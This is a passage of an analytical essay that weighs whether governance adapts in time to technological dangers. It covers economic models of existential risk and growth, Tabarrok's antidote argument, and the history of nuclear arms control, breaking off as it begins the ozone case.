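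Selection also favours whatever helps a polity survive, which may not be what civilization needs. European states became better at keeping order at home and at fighting one another. Better policing narrowed one gap in the semi-anarchic default condition, but greater skill at war made another, the lack of global governance, more dangerous. Anyone who uses this history to support the fixed-governance objection therefore has to say which gap the adaptation would close.

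### Why richer societies may buy more safety

People sometimes pay for protection before a disaster, and economic models give a reason to expect them to pay more as they grow richer. The economist Charles Jones developed the idea in *Life and Growth* (2016). As people grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them, while staying alive is worth more because they have more to enjoy. They therefore become more willing to give up consumption for safety.

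The result depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Suppose γ is 1.5 and life is just worth living at a consumption of 1 unit a year. Under the usual formula for utility, a person who consumes 9 units a year values an extra year of life at about 4 times their annual consumption. A person who consumes 18 units values it at about 6.5 times theirs. Since their annual consumption is also twice as large, a year of life is worth more than three times as much to them in goods.

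In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology raises consumption but carries a small chance of killing everyone. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy is to stop developing technology at some finite level. In a fuller version, inventors can also work on technologies that save lives, and a wealthier society moves more of its researchers and spending into medicine. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this pattern consistent with the large rise in health's share of spending and the sharp rise in alternative energy research.

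Health spending is imperfect evidence about civilizational danger, though. A patient who pays for an operation gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global pandemic gets a small share and can hope that other countries will pay instead. Growing wealth may therefore raise what people would collectively pay for safety without solving the coordination problem.

### When risk rises and then falls

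*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) applies this reasoning to the survival of civilization. With moderate parameters, existential risk in its model first rises with economic growth and later falls, an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, and without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

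In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the danger depend on technology directly. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g and determines how much people could consume. A planner chooses x, the fraction of this potential that they actually consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

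C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

C is consumption, and δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter.

The planner maximizes expected well-being and discounts the future at an ordinary rate, so the result does not rely on unusual concern for later generations. While society is poor, any sacrifice of consumption lowers well-being by more than the added safety raises it. The planner therefore keeps x at 1, and the hazard rate rises by α × g each year. As society grows richer, a small sacrifice hurts less and the future becomes more valuable. Past a certain date the planner lowers x, and if γ is greater than 1 the hazard rate starts to fall. Consumption keeps growing, though more slowly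 than technology.

Civilization has a chance of lasting only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. The condition on β concerns whether spending on protection can make society safe at all. Suppose society froze its consumption and spent all further growth on protection. With β = 2, doubling technology would then halve the hazard rate if α = 1 but double it if α = 3. If β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero.

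The condition on γ is about whether people want safety enough. The hazard rate has to fall fast enough that the total risk over all future time stays finite. If γ is greater than 1, the rate eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough. If γ equals 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total risk still grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the rate settles at a positive constant, so a catastrophe will eventually happen. Macroeconomists commonly estimate γ at between 1 and 2, which favours the optimistic case, but their estimates come from ordinary economic behaviour, not from decisions about extinction.

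Nobody can estimate β in the same way for technologies that do not exist yet, and the dispute with Bostrom depends largely on its value. A black ball against which no affordable defence exists would violate the condition that β exceed α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that this condition holds, which excludes the kind of technology that worries Bostrom most. Their model therefore supports the fixed-governance objection only for dangers that a rich and willing society can avert by spending money on safety.

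### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology that grows by 2 per cent a year. The first year might stand for 1949 and year 75 for the present, when the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year. The rate peaks around year 100 at a little under 0.2 per cent. In the long run it falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it halves roughly every 170 years. With these parameters, civilization has about a 35 per cent chance of destroying itself from year 75 onwards, even under the best policy.

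Now suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years at year 75. Civilization skips the risk of one decade. With a starting hazard rate of 0.001 that grows by 2 per cent a year, the risk it skips is

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival rises by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.011, from 65 per cent to about 65.7 per cent. The hazard rate is higher just after the jump than just before it, so people alive at the time might think the jump had made them less safe. But the jump raises the chance of long-term survival because civilization spends less time at dangerous levels of technology.

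The calculation applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist. Inventing and testing new ones adds transition risk. If each of ten experiments has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Speed matters only if running experiments close together changes how dangerous each one is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Bostrom's urn as a picture of transition risk, but his examples include both kinds. Discovering an easy way to make nuclear weapons would be a single event, but the danger from people who knew how to make them would last as long as the vulnerability remained.

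If the planner is responsive, speed also looks better for transition risk, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs about the same whether it protects against one risky biology project or ten, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this kind of saving and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

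In the most recent version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, adds that if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest rate can be finite. The commentary nevertheless concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That goes too far, since a society already growing faster than the safest rate would reduce its risk by slowing down.

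### What if the planner is slow or divided?

The planner in these models knows how dangerous each technology is, controls the whole world and acts immediately. All three assumptions favour the fixed-governance objection. Assuming that the planner controls the whole world amounts to assuming that global governance already exists, because no government in the models has to fear another.

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early version disputes this assumption in a forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Others in the thread credit the comment to Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk. He argues that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. A richer government is more willing to pay for safety, but it may see the dangerous weapon as the safe choice if it thinks restraint will let a rival overpower it. Growth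 alone does not remove this kind of incentive, which underlies Type 2a vulnerabilities.

In a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) replaces the planner with competing teams. If racing raises consumption, the teams eventually become rich enough to stop, so part of the wealth effect remains. The outcome is still often inefficient, and teams that race to build powerful AI may invest less in safety than a planner would. Trust between teams helps, as does a large lead, which sometimes lets a team adopt the ideal level of safety and still win. Rivalry therefore weakens the tendency towards safety but doesn't always eliminate it.

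Even a single government might be far from the optimum. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who estimate that well-targeted spending of $400 billion over a decade would lower the decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85 per cent by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would remove about 5 per cent of the risk for less than 0.1 per cent of world consumption. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, put actual spending aimed specifically at such risks at about $100 million a year as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low as a measure of total effort, since it leaves out regulatory costs and work that also prevents smaller disasters. The risk estimates are also educated guesses, but if they are roughly right, governments are passing up very cheap reductions in risk that an optimal planner would buy.

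Delay matters surprisingly little in the simulation. If the planner begins to restrain consumption twenty years late and then follows the best policy, the chance of survival falls by only about 0.6 percentage points with the parameters above, because the hazard rate starts low and grows by 2 per cent a year. The result would be very different after a capability jump, which the smooth formula rules out.

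The bigger problem arises when technology accelerates and safety policy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate equals the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Safety policy is the same at every date in both cases, but surviving the faster growth would require a better policy.

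Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failure can overturn their conclusion, but only if the failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more cautious future sooner. Whether real failures are that severe is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a danger that one government can handle and one that comes from rivalry between governments.

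### Antidotes and windows of vulnerability

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that fast and varied invention can reduce danger even without an optimal planner. Some inventions are what he calls antidotes. Vaccines, better protective equipment or improved human immunity could counter bioterrorism, and stronger buildings, or cheap energy that lets people live further apart, could limit the damage from easy nuclear weapons. Other inventions help less directly, by making a society rich enough to pay for protection.

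His argument rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a society with every possible technology would be safe, so danger comes only from discovering things in the wrong order. The second, which he thinks is almost certainly true, is that every black ball has at least one antidote of its own. He infers that more inventors should draw from the urn at the same time, because a black ball and its antidote may then come out together. He also infers that they should draw faster, because an antidote that comes out after its black ball will then follow it sooner.

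Drawing more balls at once helps little if black balls are rare. Suppose an urn has ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a one in two chance of coming first. If they draw two at a time, the black ball and its antidote come out together one time in nine, which raises the chance of avoiding an unprotected black ball to about 56 per cent. But Tabarrok suggests that at most about one ball in 500 million is black. In an urn of that size, drawing a thousand balls at a time raises the chance by only about one in a million. Having many antidotes would help far more. If nine different inventions could each neutralize the black ball, it would come before all of them only one time in ten.

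The assumption that a technologically mature society would be safe may also be wrong. Bostrom allows that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no protective technology may be possible. Tabarrok can reply that Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include ideas about coordination, so a new kind of institution could provide the protection. But that protection might be the intrusive policing that Tabarrok wants to avoid, partly because he thinks a global surveillance state would itself threaten civilization.

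The argument for speed is stronger. Suppose that institutions do not respond to the danger, and that a black ball would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 20. Doubling the pace of invention moves them to years 5 and 10, which shortens the window of vulnerability from ten years to five. If each year in that window brings a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of survival rises from about 60 to 77 per cent.

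But institutions may be able to protect society before the antidote arrives. Suppose people recognize the danger in year 4 and need eight years to set up effective controls. At the original pace, the controls start to work in year 12, two years after the black ball. The table shows what happens if invention moves twice as fast, first with the response time also halved and then with it unchanged.

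| | Original pace | Double pace, 4-year response | Double pace, 8-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognize the danger | Year 4 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Black ball arrives | Year 10 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Controls start to work | Year 12 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| Antidote arrives | Year 20 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Years of exposure | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of survival | 90 per cent | 95 per cent | 77 per cent |

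If institutions do not speed up, faster invention lengthens the period of exposure from two years to five, because the warning time falls from six years to three while the controls still take eight. Extreme acceleration would shorten exposure, because the antidote would arrive almost immediately after the black ball. With these numbers, however, invention would have to become more than five times as fast before exposure fell below the original two years, so a moderate acceleration is worse than either none or a very large one.

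Tabarrok believes that open societies with rapid progress also adapt quickly, which would put them closer to the middle column. Technology speeds up some parts of a response, such as detecting a new disease or designing a vaccine. Other parts depend on elections, court cases, negotiations between rivals and the training of inspectors, which better computers do not shorten in proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related point by limiting their simplest result, in which speed never increases total risk, to a "perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the danger.

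Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to build protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who must set rules for an AI company before knowing how productive safety research will be. Delay by itself prolongs the danger from existing systems and does not make each step to a stronger system safer. Under one policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows its original development path. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to meet its limits on danger and delay. These figures come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than from measurement, but they show how much extra time can help when protection takes time to build and people use that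 time to build it.

Tabarrok makes a good objection to selective slowing, which is that a rule aimed at a black ball may also delay defenses against it, and only law-abiding people may follow the rule. His example is laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium for either power stations or bombs. An international ban would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from using it for electricity, while North Korea or Iran might ignore the ban. Slowing the right technology is therefore difficult, but speeding up every technology could still be unsafe if response times stay the same.

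### When state power overshoots

Even if institutions respond strongly to danger, they might not settle at a level of power that people would want. The short essay *The Buckling World Hypothesis* explores this possibility by comparing a state to a plastic ruler pressed at both ends. Under a light force, the ruler springs back from a slight bend. Beyond a critical force, the straight position becomes unstable, and the smallest bend grows until the ruler buckles up or down. The force represents technological progress, and the bend represents state power, defined as the state's capacity to prevent and mitigate threats to its security.

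At moderate levels of technology, state power returns to a middle range. A government that becomes tyrannical cannot watch everyone, so it fails to foresee the revolt that eventually limits it. Citizens, however, cannot easily bring the state down. Past the threshold, individuals can do enough harm to challenge the state continually. A government may respond with surveillance so complete that nobody can overthrow it, a far more extreme version of the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without such surveillance, the government may collapse, and dangerous weapons and a ruined environment would make order hard to restore.

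Mathematicians call this pattern a pitchfork bifurcation. A standard equation for it is dy/dt = ry − y³, where y is the distance from the middle position and r measures the pressure. If r is negative, a small departure from the middle shrinks back to zero. If r is positive, it grows until y reaches the square root of r on one side or the other. If states follow this pattern, a long record of governments returning to a moderate level of power would not show that they will return again, because the force that brought them back could disappear at the threshold.

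*The Buckling World Hypothesis* offers an analogy and no data, and one reader doubted that anyone could learn much from it. The essay concedes that a single threshold is too simple and that people, unlike a buckling ruler, can resist the forces acting on them, for example by developing technologies that reduce risk. The model also has only one scale for state power, so it cannot distinguish preventive policing from global governance.

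## Did governance catch up with nuclear weapons in time?

Governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons almost as soon as the weapons existed. In the more than eighty years since, they have slowed the spread of the weapons and cut the world's arsenals by more than four-fifths from their peak. But they have never created an authority that could stop a nuclear power from using its weapons, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026. Supporters of the fixed-governance objection and Bostrom can both find evidence in this history.

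### The plan for international control

Scientists warned of a nuclear arms race before the first atomic bomb was tested. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, wrote a memorandum in July predicting an arms race and calling for international control of atomic energy, and met Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Governments therefore had about five years from Bohr's memorandum, or four from the bombing of Hiroshima, to prevent a nuclear arms race.

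American officials designed a remedy quickly. The Secretary of State set up a committee on 7 January 1946, and its consultants delivered a detailed plan on 16 March. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could run their own power stations with licences and fuel from the Authority. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also believed, mistakenly, that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons.

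The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted to punish violators swiftly and stop states from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment. The earlier report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to outlaw atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

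Baruch and Gromyko wanted the same steps in opposite orders. Under Baruch's plan, a survey of Soviet resources would have come first, while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union would have revealed valuable secrets, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process without losing much. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could reliably check that others were not building bombs. Public debate focused on the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

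Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to explain the failure. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet government had also shown little urgency. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945.

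The episode gives the fixed-governance objection some support, because a frightening technology turned a radical proposal into official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. The consultants wrote their plan in ten weeks, but their speed made no difference to the outcome because the governments could not agree on any plan. A longer warning time might not have helped, since relations between the governments were getting worse. The bomb made control more desirable, but it also made it more dangerous to give something up first. Bostrom describes this difficulty when he doubts that a greater danger would make cooperation more likely.

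### How long did each measure take?

The agreements governments did reach were much narrower. How long they took depends heavily on when one starts counting. The table counts both from Hiroshima, when the world learned of the danger, and from an early prominent proposal for each measure.

| Measure | Took effect | Years since Hiroshima | Early proposal | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
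| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 12.0 | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | 3.6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 18.2 | Nehru's call for a halt to testing, April 1954 | 9.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 24.6 | Irish proposal at the United Nations, October 1958 | 11.4 |
| SALT I, the first limits on long-range missiles | October 1972 | 27.2 | American proposal for a freeze, January 1964 | 8.7 |
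| START I, the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals | December 1994 | 49.3 | Reagan's proposal for reductions, May 1982 | 12.6 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It has far less power than the Authority proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan, since it does not own the world's uranium mines or run its enrichment plants. Still, Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nuclear safeguards among the failed plan's legacies.

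The test ban shows how a warning shot can speed up a response. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing. Negotiators then spent years arguing over the inspections needed to detect underground tests. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground tests, in a treaty that took effect less than a year after the crisis. But diplomats had been working towards a ban since the 1950s, and the nuclear powers continued to develop new weapons through underground tests.

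The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) had tested nuclear bombs. It recognized these three and the superpowers as nuclear-weapon states. Other members agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

Response time runs until protection works, so counting only to the date a treaty takes effect understates it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mostly checked the sites that governments declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme. States did not agree on a protocol for wider inspections until 1997, more than half a century after Hiroshima.

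Whether any of this was in time depends on which disaster governments were trying to prevent. Nothing stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb in 1949. A war that could devastate civilization became possible later, as arsenals grew. Zaidi and Dafoe give figures of fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. If 10,000 is a rough threshold for devastation, the warning time from Hiroshima was about fourteen years. Only the Agency existed by then, and it had no control over the superpowers' weapons. The threshold is arbitrary, but moving the date by two or three years either way would not change the result.

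Late agreements were still useful because large arsenals created a risk of war each year rather than making war certain. An agreement that took effect in 1963 or 1972 could still reduce that risk in later years, but the delay had already exposed people to years of risk.

### The arsenals since 1972

The world's stock of warheads kept growing for another fourteen years after the superpowers signed SALT I. The agreement limited missile launchers, and both sides responded partly by putting several warheads on each missile. Soon after the signing, a study for the U.S. House of Representatives had expressed hope that the end of the superpowers' "deadly, costly competition" might be in sight.

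According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the beginning of 2026, a drop of 83 per cent. They point out that officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements, although most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for such large arsenals. In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without negotiating a treaty. START I limited long-range weapons and let each side check the other, but cuts on this scale seem unlikely without the end of the Cold War.

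The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). About 9,745 warheads are now in military stockpiles, and roughly 2,100 of them are ready for use at short notice. The peace research institute SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon too.

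The treaties have also weakened. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The pandemic halted on-site inspections in 2020 and they never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. Much of the system for checking compliance was therefore gone when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

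Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argues that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer makes sense, given China's growing arsenal and Russia's many short-range weapons. Russia wanted Britain and France to accept limits too. Bostrom warns that by the time one reluctant state is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind. In this case, the number of states whose consent seemed necessary also grew.

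The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to begin talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the old limits. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that at the end of September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" and predicted they would take a long time.

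On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the same principle 41 years earlier. A replacement for New START is unlikely to arrive soon. New START took nearly two years from the opening of talks in 2009 to its entry into force, even though relations were much better then and only two governments had to agree.

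### Two readings of the record

On the optimistic reading, governance adapted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon, and no state has used one in war since Nagasaki. In 1945 there were no nuclear inspectors, no treaty against the spread of the bomb and no agreed limits on testing. All three came later, so a prediction that assumed institutions would stay as they were in 1945 would have been wrong.

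Bostrom emphasizes that governments failed to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, although both sides acknowledged the danger and disarmament would have saved a great deal of money. He cites an estimate that the arms race cost the United States alone $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars. He concludes that without an authority able to enforce a treaty, the world has been unable to solve "this most obvious collective action problem".

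His reading assumes that nuclear disarmament would have left both sides safer. Some strategists disagree because they think fear of nuclear war also prevented a large conventional war in Europe. Bostrom concedes that nuclear weapons may have saved money by reducing other military spending, and that full disarmament might have required agreements on conventional forces too. But deterrence does not justify 70,000 warheads. Every nuclear power today except the United States and Russia has a few hundred or fewer. Even if a small arsenal was worth having, the superpowers spent decades building weapons that added to the danger and did little for their security.

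The two readings are compatible because they apply different standards. Institutions changed a good deal after 1945, but the world did not exit the semi-anarchic default condition, since nuclear powers still have no reliable way to settle disputes with each other. The nuclear case is therefore an example of a world that escaped devastation without exiting that condition. It is grounds for reassurance about later technologies only if the reasons for that escape would also apply to those technologies.

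### How much of it was luck?

The slow response did little harm if nuclear war was always very unlikely, but if the chance was high, governance did not catch up in time and the world was lucky. Carl Lundgren tried to estimate the chance in a 2013 article using a dataset of near misses. According to Bostrom, Lundgren's estimate gives the United States and the Soviet Union less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. A total risk of 50 per cent, spread evenly over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the collapse of the Soviet Union, comes to about 1.6 per cent a year.

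President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled him putting the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy knew more about American decisions than almost anyone, but he had seen no similar crises from which to calculate such odds. He also did not know everything that could go wrong. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him down.

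The international security scholars John Mueller and Kenneth Waltz hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Mueller thinks that leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want to fight another, whether or not nuclear weapons existed. Waltz thinks that the weapons themselves made leaders cautious, because anyone could see how destructive a nuclear war would be. The Cuban crisis fits this view in one respect, since Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both made concessions to avoid war.

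A near miss is hard to interpret because it shows both that something went wrong and that something prevented the disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Someone can conclude that civilization depended on one man's judgement, or that the Soviet command would have looked for further evidence before launching. If there were ten such incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 per cent, but it would fall to about 5 per cent if each had a 0.5 per cent chance. The historical record does not show how likely each incident was to escalate, so any such estimate depends largely on the analyst's judgement.

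Mueller's and Waltz's arguments explain why leaders did not choose war better than they explain why nobody started one by mistake. Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent in this debate, studied how military organizations handle dangerous equipment and found many accidents and unsafe practices. Control over the weapons was also looser than people often imagine. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, who claims that presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down the chain of command. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

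Nobody can say with confidence whether the annual risk was 1.6 per cent or a small fraction of that. But even a tenth of 1.6 per cent a year would have meant a risk of about 6.5 per cent over the same 42 years. Few people would call governance timely if it left civilization exposed to such a risk. A defender of the objection could fairly reply that a good outcome was still much more likely than a bad one.

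### What the treaties added

The difficulty of making fissile material has probably done more than any treaty to keep the bomb away from terrorists. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants, specialized equipment and years of work. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where a bomb can be made from easily available materials, individuals would still have destroyed cities even if every state had obeyed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

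A group that cannot make plutonium might still steal it, so governments have to guard it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for better locks, fences and record-keeping at former Soviet nuclear sites. Because the material is scarce and making it takes large plants, inspectors can find the plants and count the material. The difficulty of making nuclear weapons therefore helps the treaties work, and the same inspections would achieve little against a weapon that people could make from common materials.

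Physical difficulty explains much less about which states have the bomb. North Korea built one despite its poverty, while Germany and Japan could have built one long ago and chose not to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains some of this restraint, but so do American promises to defend allies and threats to punish governments that tried to get the bomb. Five states tested nuclear weapons in the nineteen years from 1945 to 1964. In the 62 years since then, only Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them and kept their weapons. The treaty may have caused this slowdown, but the spread may also have slowed because the states with the strongest motives and the most advanced industries had already built their bombs.

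Secure second-strike forces probably did more than treaties to discourage a deliberate attack between the superpowers. Many strategists believe that by the mid-1960s both could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, mainly because they had missile submarines. Each built its submarines for its own protection, so this improvement did not require them to cooperate. For roughly fifteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the rivals had neither a secure ability to retaliate nor a treaty limiting their arsenals, and American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis than they did later.

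Governance later reinforced this balance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to keep their missile defences very small, so that neither could hope to attack and then block the retaliation. The agreement lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. The treaty could not prevent accidents or false alarms, and it would have been little use if submarines had been easy to find.

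Soviet submarines may have been easier to find than the Soviet Union realized. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where they were. If he was right, stability during that period depended partly on Soviet leaders not knowing how exposed their submarines were. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten the ability of countries with small arsenals to retaliate. Cheaper enrichment methods could also let states or smaller groups make fissile material in plants that inspectors would struggle to detect. Governments would then have to rely much more on agreements, at a time when the United States and Russia have no binding limits on their arsenals.

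## Why was ozone depletion governed faster than biological weapons and climate change?

Nuclear agreements took decades, but nuclear weapons may be an unusually hard case, because governments thought their survival depended on them. In a footnote, Bostrom finds the world's efforts against global warming discouraging but says that the Montreal Protocol successfully addressed ozone depletion. Biological weapons are another useful case, because governments quickly agreed to ban them but never agreed on how to check that everyone obeyed.

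### Three responses compared

In the table below, a danger counts as recognized once scientists or governments have described it in a prominent document, and a rule counts as working once the harm it targets has stopped growing.

| | Ozone depletion | Biological weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger recognized | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1925 at the latest, Geneva Protocol | 1979, report for the US National Academy of Sciences |
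| Binding rule in force | 1989, Montreal Protocol | 1928, ban on use; 1975, ban on possession | 2005, Kyoto Protocol, for some rich countries |
| Rule working | About 2000, when ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked | No clear date; a large Soviet programme survived into the 1990s | Not yet; fossil-fuel emissions reached a record in 2025 |
| Check on compliance | Reports on production and trade, and measurements of the air | No formal verification | Under the Paris Agreement, national reports and expert review |

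By these measures, even the ozone response was fairly slow. A binding international rule came fifteen years after the first warning, and ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica began to decline about eleven years after that.

Governments can agree quickly on rules that achieve little. Britain presented a draft ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and states signed a convention in April 1972. The Paris Agreement took effect less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the Montreal Protocol took more than fifteen months. The ozone case differs from the other two because the Montreal Protocol changed what people did.

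### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

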